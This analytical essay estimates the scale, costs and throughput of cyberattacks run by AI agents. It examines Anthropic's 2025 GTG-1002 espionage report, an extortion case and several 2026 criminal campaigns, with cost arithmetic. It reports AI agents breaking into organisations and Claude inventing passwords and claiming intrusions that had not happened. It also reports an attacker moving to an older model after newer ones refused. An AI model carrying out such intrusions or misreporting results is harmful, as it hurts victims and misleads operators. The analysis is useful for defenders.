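Criminals and governments were hitting thousands of victims at once long before they had AI agents. Three attacks make this case well.

The first is WannaCry, a ransomware worm that struck on 12 May 2017. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), it reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for England's National Health Service (NHS), though the attack did not specifically target the NHS. A researcher stopped it that evening by activating a kill switch.

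ITPro's *What is WannaCry?* gives an estimate of $4 billion for the worldwide losses. Even a single victim's losses are hard to estimate. The British government's estimate for the NHS, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *WannaCry Cost NHS £92 Million*, includes only about £19 million for cancelled appointments and other direct effects of losing access to systems. Imperial College London's *NHS cyber-attacks could delay life-saving care and cost millions* puts the lost activity at infected hospitals at £5.9 million, but reports no significant fall in activity across all hospitals together, because others took on some of the work. The measured harm therefore depends heavily on whether it covers only the infected hospitals or the whole health service.

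NotPetya followed in June 2017, spreading from the servers of a Ukrainian software firm into the networks of companies around the world. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, although the security company ESET placed 80% of the damage in Ukraine. The White House estimated the total at $10 billion. By the end of 2017, companies had reported only $1.2 billion in losses, according to a count by the security company Cybereason in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review*. That count was still rising, and many victims never publish a figure, so the true total was probably much higher, but the $10 billion remains an estimate.

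The break-even rule explains little about NotPetya, because a military that wants to cause disruption doesn't need to earn back its costs. Such attacks can be worth making at any price the government is willing to pay.

In the third case, the criminal group Cl0p stole data in May 2023 through a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program. A year later, Emsisoft's *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach* counted 2,771 affected organisations and 95.8 million people, compared with nearly 400 organisations in an early SecurityWeek count. The number kept rising partly because many victims had never used MOVEit themselves. The BBC and British Airways, for example, lost data through Zellis, a payroll company. Cl0p took data from hundreds of MOVEit systems, so there were far fewer intrusions than victims.

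Emsisoft illustrates the possible cost by multiplying the number of people affected by $165, IBM's average cost per stolen record, which gives $15.8 billion. This is only a rough illustration, because some people are counted more than once and a company that loses ten million records is unlikely to spend ten times as much as one that loses a million.

All three attacks reached more victims than any known campaign by AI agents, and none needed a language model. They partly support the argument about attack volume, since they show that many intrusions, most against victims nobody had picked out, can add up to billions of dollars in damage. But they also make it less obvious that AI creates the danger.

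Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, support this doubt with evidence from a collection of more than 100 million posts on underground forums and chat channels, spanning over 15 years. Cybercrime had already become a service industry, in which buyers with little skill rent ready-made tools and access. Beginners gained less from AI coding assistants than from existing scripts, and most of the useful adoption was in businesses that were already highly automated, such as social media bots and romance scams. Hughes and colleagues expect AI to intensify this industry rather than fundamentally change it. Their paper came out in March 2026, before the largest agent campaigns, and it doesn't cover governments or serious organised crime. Criminals who profit from using agents also have little reason to discuss them on a forum.

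The best reply to the objection is that agents can adapt to each target. WannaCry and the MOVEit thefts each reached so many victims because the victims shared a weakness, which also made the attacks easier to stop. One kill switch halted WannaCry, and MOVEit's maker issued a fix for the first flaw within days of the earliest known thefts. Cl0p probably took data quickly, without locking any files, so that it could reach as many organisations as possible before the fix. A weakness shared by thousands of organisations is rare and valuable, but it loses most of its value once people start installing the patch.

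An agent can attack targets that have nothing in common. Zhuo and colleagues write that existing automated tools follow pre-programmed rules to exploit known flaws, while agents can adjust to systems they have not encountered before. A thousand small companies may each have a different mistake in their set-ups, and no single patch would fix them all. When the October agents found no weakness in a big company's public application, they looked for another way in, whereas a fixed script would have stopped.

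The reply is much weaker when a fixed script would work just as well. The criminal who got into more than 600 firewalls relied on weak passwords, which ordinary software has been able to guess for decades. A script is also the better tool for a flaw that many organisations share. It costs almost nothing per target and can reach 200,000 computers in a day, whereas the October hacker's agents got into a little over 100 websites. An agent may still help find the flaw or write the script, and it may be useful after the break-in, when every network looks different, but in these cases the script produces the volume.

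Agents therefore matter most for organisations that no script can get into and no skilled person would bother with. It is hard to tell how many there are, because the 10% success rate in October combines intrusions that needed an agent with any that a script could have managed. Separating them would require running an ordinary scanner against the same sites.

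## The 2025 espionage campaign against about thirty organisations

The first publicly reported campaign in which AI agents did most of the work targeted major technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, rather than small, neglected organisations. Skilled spies would probably have thought these targets worth attacking even without AI. The campaign matters for attack volume because the agents worked on several targets at once, and people spent only minutes on stages that took the agents hours.

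### What Anthropic found

In mid-September 2025, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged suspicious use of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and staff began to investigate. Over the next ten days they banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic published its report in November and named the attackers GTG-1002. GTG stands for "generative threat group", the company's label for people who misuse AI in this way.

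Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified under oath about the case in December (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He said that Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. The ten days of investigation bring the total to about three and a half weeks at most. When Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken so long, Graham replied that the group had worked hard to hide what it was doing.

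Anthropic counted roughly thirty targets and confirmed a "handful" of intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) puts the number at "as many as four" and reports that the hackers stole sensitive information in some cases. Four out of thirty is about 13%, close to the success rate in the October 2026 campaign, but with so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 31%. Anthropic also interrupted the campaign, so some failed attempts might have succeeded later. It could see only what the group did with Claude, so it may have missed intrusions the group finished with other tools.

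Some accounts of the campaign did not distinguish targets from victims. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by describing a breach of at least thirty organisations. At the hearing, Magaziner called the campaign an attack on the United States, and the investor Michael Coates, a witness, said its targets were across the country. But Graham's written testimony mentions only foreign governments and global companies. Anthropic told the Journal that no intrusion into the US government had succeeded, but would not say whether the group had tried.

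Anthropic is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Graham cited technical evidence from the network the attackers used to hide their connections, and targets that matched known Chinese interests. The operators also worked Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks, and stopped for national holidays. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the company had other evidence it could not disclose.

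The attackers' office hours are weak evidence, since anyone can imitate them, and outsiders can't check the other evidence. According to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*, China's foreign ministry said Anthropic had made the accusation without evidence. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of cyberattacks, describes a "likely China nexus", but it summarises published reports, so it doesn't add independent support.

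Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that Chinese state hackers would use a big American model, because its maker was likely to notice. Saade would have expected them to build their own, and suggested to CyberScoop that they wanted to be seen. That is hard to reconcile with their efforts to hide. Graham gave Congress a simpler explanation, which is that American models were the best available.

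For attack volume, the attackers' identity matters mainly because governments don't need to earn back their costs. If Anthropic is right that a government was behind the campaign, the campaign isn't evidence that such attacks pay for themselves.

### Hours for the agents, minutes for the people

People chose the targets and built the software framework that gave agents their tasks and tracked the results. The agents examined each target's systems, looked for weaknesses and reported what they found. A person then decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. People also approved the use of stolen passwords to reach further systems and made the final decision on which data to take. Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign, where "campaign" seems to mean the work against one target.

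Anthropic's full report gives timings for two examples. In one, agents spend one to four hours finding a weakness, preparing an attack, breaking in and initially exploring the system, and a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval. In the other, agents spend two to six hours copying and sorting the contents of a database, and a person spends five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

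If the shorter human times go with the shorter AI times, and the longer with the longer, people account for 3% to 5% of the total time in these examples. Anthropic's overall estimate of the human share is higher, at 10% to 20% of the effort. Both figures can be right, because the examples leave out some human work, such as choosing the target. But Anthropic does not say how many intrusions the examples are based on, or whether failed attempts took as long. The examples are therefore better read as a rough indication that a person had time to supervise more than one intrusion, rather than as measured averages.

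Anthropic inferred from the pace and pattern of the group's requests that AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work in the attacks. At its busiest, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second, far faster than anyone can type. The agents also took in much more data than they wrote, so Anthropic concludes that they were analysing stolen material themselves rather than explaining things to a person.

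This is good evidence that nobody was directing each step, but it doesn't establish the percentage, which depends on what counts as a step. Graham described the percentage to Congress both as a share of the campaign's tasks and as a share of work that "previously required humans". These claims differ because ordinary software has long been able to do some of the tasks without a person. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, wrote that it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done.

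The percentage also leaves out the work of building the framework, which Klein told CyberScoop was the hardest part of the system and had to be done by people. This work matters less as the number of targets grows. If the framework took 600 hours to build, that would be 20 hours of skilled labour per target for thirty targets, which is substantial, but only 36 minutes per target for a thousand. A campaign against thirty targets therefore gets only a small part of the saving in labour such a framework makes possible.

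Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human manager. This fits the upper end of the range, because a person who does 10% of the work can get through ten times as much of it. At 20%, the gain is fivefold. Either way, the saving in labour helps a lone criminal more than a well-funded spy agency, which may already have had the ten people.

The agents kept separate records for each target and could resume work days later. The group also spread the tasks over many accounts, each using its own copies of the model. Anthropic doesn't say how many targets were active at the same time, but if only four intrusions succeeded, the agents can't have been working inside more than four organisations at once. Most of the parallel work must have been studying targets and trying to get in. Attackers most need to do this part in bulk, since most attempts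 fail.

### False findings and other limits

Claude often overstated what it had found and occasionally invented data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. Klein told the Journal that Claude sometimes claimed to have entered an internal system when it hadn't. The operators therefore had to check every result before relying on it.

The framework's cost per target falls as the number of targets grows, but the time needed to check each result doesn't fall in the same way. Anthropic gives no rate for false findings, so this example uses an invented one. Suppose agents attack 1,000 organisations and get into 100, but also wrongly report success at a tenth of the other 900. The operator receives 190 reports of success, and checking them all at 20 minutes each takes more than 60 hours. Nearly half of the reports (90) are false, even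 though the agents are wrong about only 9% of the targets, because failures are so much more common than successes.

Some of this checking is easy to automate. A program can test whether a password works, but it is harder to tell whether a document is really secret. Anthropic described false findings as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The fully autonomous server that Google's researchers found a year later suggests that false findings are not an obstacle to every kind of attack, at least where the attacker can tolerate mistakes.

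Graham named two more limits, one of which was that the attack needed a human operator at several points. It is hard to know how much of this human involvement was necessary. The group may have needed people to catch the model's errors, but a spy agency would also want people to decide whether to break into a foreign ministry, however good its AI agents were.

The campaign also used no fundamentally new methods. The group relied mostly on freely available security tools, which it connected to Claude through its own software. This limited the campaign's sophistication but does little to weaken the argument about attack volume.

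In their later study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues found that GTG-1002 had used 30 attack techniques. The median was 16, but dozens of accounts that they rated as medium risk had used at least as many as GTG-1002. They still gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, against an average of about 47, because of the way it had agents carry out one stage after another. The score combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact, so a high score can reflect potential harm rather than actual damage.

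### The critics and Anthropic's replies

Much of the criticism was about missing evidence. Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses or the digital fingerprints of files, so that others can look for the same attacker in their own networks, but Anthropic published none. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on, and that existing defences could detect the off-the-shelf methods it described. A specialist who goes by djnn complained in The Stack that very little of the report could be verified because it did not identify the tools, the stolen information or the organisations at risk.

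Publishing such evidence was possible in some cases. A month earlier, the security company Volexity had published indicators along with its description of a suspected Chinese group that used language models. Volexity also explained why it was hard to be sure the hackers had used AI, and based its conclusion that they had on several signs together, including some nonsensical decisions.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared its indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements, and did not want to make them public. This partly answers Beaumont's complaint, because some defenders did get indicators they could act on, but it doesn't help anyone else judge whether the report is accurate. BleepingComputer asked for technical information about the attacks and received no answer.

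Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which originally said that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The next day, the company changed this to thousands of requests in all, often several per second. The first figure, meant to show how far the attack exceeded human speed, was too high by a factor of hundreds.

Other critics questioned the company's motives. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun worked for a competitor and had his own interest in the question, but Anthropic does have a conflict of interest. It sells the model that the hackers used, and a story about the model's power is also a kind of advertisement. In the testimony where he described the campaign, Graham also argued for restrictions on selling advanced chips to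 China, a policy that Anthropic favours.

These interests are a reason to want outside evidence, but not a strong reason to think the campaign never happened. Anthropic admitted that attackers had got past its safeguards, which is embarrassing for a company that advertises its caution, and it volunteered that its model had invented results. Graham repeated the main claims under oath. The figures that depend on Anthropic's judgement, such as the 80% to 90% and the ten-person team, deserve more doubt than the basic account of agents attacking several organisations at once.

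Later evidence supports the general pattern better than the details. Guru and colleagues added in June 2026 that GTG-1002 had got into government and critical infrastructure targets in more than one country, but they also work for Anthropic. Fagerland, from outside the company, observed agents doing much the same thing on a larger scale in the October 2026 campaign. That makes the 2025 report more believable, but it can't confirm who GTG-1002 was or what the group took.

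### Few victims, and an extortion case with more

The campaign is weak evidence that many intrusions add up to large-scale harm. The group attacked few targets and chose them for their value. If the four or so successful intrusions did serious damage, that would be mostly because those victims were important. We could infer little from it about what happens when agents break into a thousand ordinary companies.

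No estimate of the damage exists, and Anthropic has not named the victims. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the story was not about "what the attack was able to accomplish". Losses from espionage are hard to estimate even for the victim, because a stolen design or a diplomat's password may cause harm years later or never. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its continuing access to other teams. Anthropic would no longer have been able to see any harm those teams did, so the lack of an estimate does not mean there was little damage.

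There is also no figure for what the campaign cost. Anthropic presumably knows how much the banned accounts used its model, but it has not published the number of tokens or their price. The cost per attempt is therefore missing too, although outsiders could estimate it for the October 2026 campaign.

A case Anthropic disclosed three months earlier fits the argument about volume better. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. The scheme may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal chose victims from the results of broad searches for vulnerable systems on the internet.

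The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 and were occasionally higher. Claude analysed the victims' stolen financial records to work out how much to ask for. Carlini and colleagues had predicted this kind of tailoring. Cost limited the blackmail of individual employees that they described, but it matters much less here, because a criminal can easily afford to have a model read the accounts of an organisation that might pay $100,000.

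Anthropic doesn't say how many victims paid. If all 17 had paid amounts within the usual range, the criminal would have collected between about $1.3 million and $8.5 million. If only 30% had paid, as in the ransomware example from Murray and colleagues, the total would have been roughly $0.4 million to $2.6 million. The victims would also have had to pay for investigations, legal advice and repairs. These sums are far below any likely severity threshold, but they are large for one person's work in one month.

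The figures for the extortion case are also incomplete. Anthropic gives the number of organisations affected but not the number of attempts, so readers cannot calculate a success rate or tell how much effort went into failed attempts.

By Anthropic's account, people directed the extortion much more closely than the espionage. Yet the extortionist affected at least four times as many organisations as the spies are known to have entered. The choice of victims probably explains more of this difference than the agents do. The spies wanted particular organisations and failed to enter most of them, while the extortionist could take any that were vulnerable. A criminal who did the same but used the spies' division of labour could attack far more organisations than either did. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the spies' way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated,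 including criminals working alone.

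## What one intrusion costs

Anthropic has not published the cost of the 2025 espionage campaign, but two criminal campaigns in 2026 left enough records for outsiders to estimate what the attackers spent. The resulting figures are easy to misread because people divide the spending by different counts. Cost per attempt is total spending divided by all attempts. Cost per successful intrusion is total spending, including on failed attempts, divided by the number of intrusions that succeeded. Cost per harmful outcome divides the same total by only the intrusions that led to a particular kind of loss, such as stolen card details.

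If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and a share h of the successes leads to that loss, then on average:

Cost per successful intrusion = c/p

Cost per harmful outcome = c/(p × h)

If an attempt costs $20, one attempt in ten succeeds, and one success in twenty leads to a loss, then the average cost is $200 per success and $4,000 per loss.

### One campaign, three costs

The security company Gambit recovered a server from which a criminal was running AI agents against online retailers. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) reconstructs the campaign from the server's logs, the stolen data and traces on the victims' websites. The $25 in the title comes from the criminal's cost review, in which 101 completed scans cost an average of $25.46 each, ranging from $3.13 to $79.31. But a scan appears to cover only the search for weaknesses, which one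 agent did before others tried to break in. The 101 scans cost about $2,600 in total, a small part of what the criminal spent.

The account that paid for the models showed $7,005.71 spent over the four weeks to 25 August. The agents then ran for three more weeks at about twice the daily number of model calls, and Sela puts the total at $12,000 to $18,000. If spending also doubled in those three weeks, the total would be about $17,500, so the lower end of the range is possible only if the average call became cheaper.

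News reports give other numbers. The Business Times reports 25 breached companies, while Таралеж's *Хакер използва AI, за да проникне в десетки организации за пет дни*, a Bulgarian article based on Forbes reporting, gives at least 30 websites and a cost of about $8,000. Sela counts at least 27 companies between 10 and 15 September. The 30 may be higher because a company can have several websites, and $8,000 would fit a total from soon after 25 August. Sela's figures are better to use, although some of the 27 depend on the agents' own claims of success, which Gambit could only partly check.

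On Sela's estimates, the criminal spent about $5,000 to $11,000 in the last three weeks, or $240 to $520 a day. The count of 27 companies covers six days, which at that rate cost about $1,400 to $3,100. The criminal launched 105 attacks in those six days, which gives the first two rows of the table. Dividing the full $12,000 to $18,000 by 27 would give roughly $440 to $670 per successful intrusion, which is too high because that spending covers seven weeks.

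| Measure | Spending | Divided by | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | $1,400–3,100 | 105 attacks | $13–30 |
| Per successful intrusion | $1,400–3,100 | 27 companies | $50–115 |
| Per company with stolen cards | $12,000–18,000 | 2 companies | $6,000–9,000 |

The first two costs may be slightly too low, since some of the September attacks probably used scans that the criminal had paid for in August. The last row uses the whole campaign because Sela does not say when the card thefts happened.

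The cost per harmful outcome also depends a lot on what counts as harm. The criminal took more than 600,000 card records from just two companies, but also planted skimmers, code that copies card details as shoppers type them in. Sela's summary mentions skimmers at five companies. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Gambit confirmed skimmers at 19 of the named victims and found them on more than 100 other websites. If each of the 19 counts as a harmful outcome, the cost per outcome falls to between $630 and $950. Some of the harm was of no use to the criminal, as in one case where an agent deleted a victim's data while cleaning up after itself.

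### What tests leave out

Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* measures costs in much more controlled conditions. Wiz, a cloud security company, and Irregular built ten test websites, each with a flaw modelled on a real case. Each site also held a "flag", a unique piece of text that an agent could normally obtain only by exploiting the flaw. The researchers tested three leading models of 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three solved the same nine challenges. With failed runs included, the cost per success was under $1 for six challenges and between $1 and $10 for the other three.

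In the three more expensive challenges, 30% to 60% of runs succeeded, at around $2 a run. The cost per success was therefore about $3.30 to $6.70. Even at a 30% success rate, five runs cost about $10 and give an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵), so an attacker who can try again without being noticed has little need for a reliable agent.

The press has reported much higher figures. Goldman (2026), in *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business*, reports that the agents solved the challenges for under $50, compared with close to $100,000 for human researchers. These look like totals for the whole set, because the upper cost limits for the nine solved challenges add up to $36 and the bug bounties listed for the original flaws add up to $92,300. A bug bounty is what a company pays someone for reporting a flaw. The amount depends on the report's value to the company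 as well as the work involved, so comparing it with a token bill exaggerates how much labour the agents saved.

The flags make these costs close to a lower bound for the models in the test. A flag confirms that an attack has succeeded, so the agent can stop. Wiz and Irregular found that without flags, agents reported more false findings and exaggerated minor ones, which adds the costs of extra work and checking. The researchers also knew that every site had a flaw, because an experienced human tester had solved each challenge beforehand. A criminal can spend money attacking a website that has no flaw an agent could find.

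When Wiz and Irregular gave the agents the domain that hosted all the challenges, without naming a target, the agents found fewer flags, and each flag cost 2 to 2.5 times as much to find. The agents jumped between sites and often failed to follow up promising leads. Even this test was easier than a real search, because the flags were certain to be there.

In a real investigation for a Wiz customer, an agent worked for about an hour and took roughly 500 actions without finding how an attacker had got in. A person found the answer in about five minutes by searching more widely. The agent had started with three web addresses from an earlier search and never looked far beyond them. This is a single case. The researchers also thought better preparation would improve their agents, so the test costs aren't a strict minimum even for those models.

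*Ransomware 3.0* (2025), a paper by researchers at New York University, gives a lower figure still: about $0.70 per run for their prototype, in which a language model runs the later stages of a ransomware attack. The prototype starts on a machine that the attacker already controls, so the figure excludes the cost of breaking in. It also excludes the cost of negotiating with the victim and collecting the money. The figure therefore shouldn't be compared with a cost per successful intrusion.

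Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) reports a case, described by Amazon's threat researchers, in which agents spent about 16 hours failing to get into one university server and more than six hours trying passwords elsewhere. They then found a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging application and could place files on its server about 11 minutes after they began to examine it. A test of that application alone would have measured the 11 minutes but not the hours spent on failed attempts.

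Each successful intrusion costs more in a real campaign than in a test if fewer of the real websites have a flaw the agent can exploit. Suppose an agent costs $2 per run and succeeds half the time on websites with a suitable flaw. In a test where every website has one, each success costs $4. If only one real website in twenty has one, each success costs $2/(0.05 × 0.5), or $80. The agent is equally capable in both cases, and the extra $76 is spent on websites it could never have entered.

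### The $50 intrusion

The figure for the October 2026 campaign is similar. Fagerland estimated that it used $5,000 in tokens, or $4 per attempt, which comes to about $50 for each of the roughly 100 successful intrusions. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026) gives NorForge's average as about $5 per task, including tasks that failed or that the hacker stopped early. The difference between $4 and $5 probably comes from rounding and from counting tasks instead of websites.

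These estimates are rough. NorForge had no usage data to calculate an exact cost, according to *Tin tặc dùng AI xâm nhập website*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. The number of successful break-ins is also uncertain. If agents had falsely reported a third of the 100 break-ins, each real one would have cost $75.

A day of an agent's work probably cost so little because the model was cheap. The tasks ran on a component whose name suggests that it combined Anthropic's Claude Code tool with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model. The strongest models can cost far more over a long session. One 2026 intrusion with ARTEX, an open-source framework for running such agents, used 1.4 billion tokens. If these were all tokens that the model read, they would cost $280 at Fable's price for stored text and $11,200 at its full price.

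Attackers can keep the average cost of an intrusion down by using better models only where they need them. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes a group that appears to have switched from DeepSeek V4 Flash to the Pro version for targets that the cheaper model couldn't enter. The last few successes can then cost much more than the average. Suppose a criminal tries 1,000 targets at $4 each and enters 100, then tries the other 900 again at $20 each and enters 45 more. The first 100 successes cost $40 each and the next 45 cost $400 each, although the overall average is only about $150. The second round is worthwhile only if those 45 intrusions bring in more than $400 each on average.

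Under the break-even rule, an attack pays when the average gain from a success exceeds the cost per success. At $50 per success, that gain can be very small. But TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* says the October hacker wanted lasting access to shopping and payment systems, which could later be used to steal money. If only one intrusion in twenty ever brings in money, those that do must average more than $1,000 each. The campaign is good evidence that break-ins were cheap, but nobody has shown how many brought in money, so it does little to show that they were profitable.

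The retailers' case is a little clearer. Selling every stolen card record for three cents each would cover even the highest estimate of the token bill. A profit is therefore plausible, but investigators have not established whether anybody used the cards.

At $4 per attempt, token costs would hardly matter for ransomware. In an example from Murray and colleagues, a completed attack brings in $165,000 on average, or $132,000 after the gang takes its share. That $132,000 would pay for more than 30,000 failed attempts. If criminals make far fewer attempts than this, something other than token prices must be holding them back.

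### What the token bill leaves out

The most obvious missing cost is the operator's time. The criminal who attacked the retailers typed 1,951 prompts into the agent that ran the campaign, which Sela describes as only a few per target. If each prompt took five minutes, including reading the agent's results, the criminal worked for about 160 hours. At $50 an hour, that time is worth about $8,000, or roughly half the token bill, though it would be worth less to somebody with no better way of earning money.

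Somebody also has to prepare the attacks, and some of that work never leads to an attempted break-in. In late August the same criminal's agents scanned 138 systems in nine days, using 633 hours of scanning time, and only some of the results led to an attempt. The token bill includes that scanning, but it can leave out other preparation. In the campaign that used two versions of DeepSeek, one task against a supplier of semiconductor equipment started with shared passwords and other information that somebody must have gathered beforehand, and the bill for that task would not include the cost of gathering it.

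Building a framework for the agents used to be another large cost. The 2026 criminals avoided most of that work by using free, open-source frameworks, so leaving this cost out probably matters less than it did a year earlier. They still needed servers, and had to replace them when defenders shut them down. Таралеж reports that the retailers' attacker quickly set up new servers after the internet company Cloudflare began disconnecting the old ones.

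The cost of being caught is the hardest to estimate. It is the probability of punishment multiplied by how bad the punishment would be for the attacker. An attacker who would give up $1 million to avoid prison and has a 1% chance of going there because of a campaign bears an expected cost of $10,000. Spread over 100 successful intrusions, that adds $100 to each, twice the October campaign's token cost. This cost may be close to zero for a criminal in a country that won't prosecute.

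Attackers can lose money by being caught even if no one is arrested. Both campaigns came to light because researchers got into the attackers' systems, and defenders can then warn victims and remove the attackers' access. A criminal who has spent $50 on an intrusion loses that money if the victim shuts it down before it earns anything. More attempts also leave more traces, so these losses may grow faster than the number of attempts.

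Even if all these omissions tripled the cost of the retailers' campaign, a successful intrusion would have cost about $150 to $350. That is far more than the headline $25 but much less than a skilled person would charge for several days' work. The claim that intrusions have become cheap therefore holds even with incomplete token bills, at least for poorly defended websites.

### Who pays for the computing

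Attackers can avoid even the token bill by using someone else's account. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, ran decoy servers that imitated AI model services and recorded the requests attackers' agents sent them between 3 October and 5 November 2026. In the most significant ARTEX campaign AWS found, attackers stole credentials for AI models and used that access to look for more credentials.

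Such a campaign can sustain itself if each stolen account provides enough model use to steal at least one more before its owner cuts it off. Suppose an account provides $500 worth of model use and stealing another takes $200 worth. Each account then leads to 2.5 others, and the campaign can grow without the attacker buying any tokens. If owners limited the loss to $100 per account, each account would lead to only 0.5 others on average, and the campaign would run out of accounts.

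Finding stolen access takes work, and a criminal who uses a stolen account gives up the chance to sell it. But under the break-even rule, an attack that would lose money at the full token price can be profitable when the account's owner pays for the tokens, so criminals may attack poorer victims and accept lower success rates. The owner's bill is also part of the total harm.

The victims' computers are another possible source of computing power. Anyone who controls a powerful enough computer can run an open-weight model on it, and no provider can stop them by closing an account. An adaptive worm, which adjusts its attack to each machine, could in principle run such a model on infected machines to work out how to infect others. Its computing power would grow as it spread, and the victims would pay for the electricity and hardware, so the attacker's budget would no longer limit the number of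 attempts. Most office computers are too weak to run the best models, however, so the worm would have to find suitable machines or use a smaller, less able model.

### Falling prices

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The rate varies a lot between tasks. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in under eighteen months, from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. At 13-fold a year, it would have fallen about 47-fold over eighteen months.

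If the cost of intrusions fell at the average rate Epoch estimates, a successful one that costs $50 in tokens in October 2026 would cost less than $4 a year later and about 30 cents a year after that. But Epoch's estimate holds the task fixed, and attackers and defenders both change the task. The tests by Wiz and Irregular found costs below $10 per success in 2025, while the real campaigns of autumn 2026 cost at least $50 despite another year of falling prices. Real websites are harder than tests, so this doesn't mean that intrusions became more expensive, but it does mean that benchmark prices are a poor guide to what intrusions cost in the field, and perhaps to how quickly that cost will fall.

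There is no reason to expect the other costs of an intrusion to fall 13-fold along with token prices. If a successful intrusion costs $50 in tokens and $100 in labour, servers and risk, a 13-fold fall in token prices reduces the total from $150 to about $104, a saving of less than a third. Even free tokens would only reduce it to $100. More capable agents could also reduce the labour cost, but that saving would not come from cheaper tokens.

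Attackers may also spend the savings on more capable attempts. Someone willing to pay $4 per attempt could keep paying $4 and let agents work longer, or use a stronger model. The cost per attempt would then stay the same while the success rate rose, or while attackers moved on to better-defended organisations, so a steady token bill would be a misleading sign of safety.

Attackers also can't always use the model that offers the best value. The attacker who targeted the retailers used Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, because newer ones had refused the requests. Such refusals do little to limit attackers as long as other capable models comply. In the campaign that used two versions of DeepSeek, neither those models nor the Chinese model GLM refused.

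Defences would have to improve a great deal to offset cheaper tokens. Suppose the token cost per attempt falls 13-fold and the success rate starts at 10%. To keep the token cost per successful intrusion at $50, defenders would have to push the success rate below 0.8%. That seems unlikely within a year for the kinds of website that agents entered in October, so the token cost of getting into them will probably keep falling, even if the full cost falls much more slowly.

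## How many intrusions can run at once

Cheap attempts add up to a large campaign only if an attacker can make many of them in the time available. Throughput is the number of attempts or successful intrusions per unit of time. A campaign's throughput can differ greatly depending on whether one counts attempts, accesses or deep compromises. An access is an attempt that gets the attacker into at least one machine or account. A deep compromise is an access that the attacker extends to much of the organisation's network, for example by gaining domain administrator privileges.

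### Little's law

Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, links throughput to the number of attempts in progress:

Number running = starts per day × average duration in days

If 60 customers an hour enter a shop and stay for ten minutes on average, about ten are inside at any time. This holds whether everyone stays for ten minutes or most leave at once and a few stay for hours. But the averages have to cover a period much longer than a typical stay.

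The hacker behind the October 2026 campaign had roughly 50 attack projects running at any time, if each ran for 23 hours (0.96 days). The hacker began on 25 September, according to NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, and launched 1,139 projects in about 22 days, or 52 a day. *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* reports 14 control panels for Cairn, the open-source platform that coordinated the agents, so each panel would have had three or four projects going, which seems plausible.

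The 23-hour figure probably covers only the attempts that succeeded, though. NDTV, the Russian article and Báo Gia Lai all present it that way, and Báo Gia Lai attributes it to NorForge's own report. Only *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* gives it as the average for all attacks. About nine projects in ten failed, so the overall average depends mostly on how long the failures ran. If they ran for 5 hours each, the average project took 6.8 hours and about 15 projects were running at once. If they ran for 46 hours each, about 94 projects were running at once.

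Either is possible. The hacker stopped some projects early, but an agent that finds no way in has no obvious point to give up, and at least one project ran for more than five days. Fifty is a middle guess, but the rate of successful intrusions doesn't depend on it. A little over 100 accesses in 22 days is about five a day, however long the failures took.

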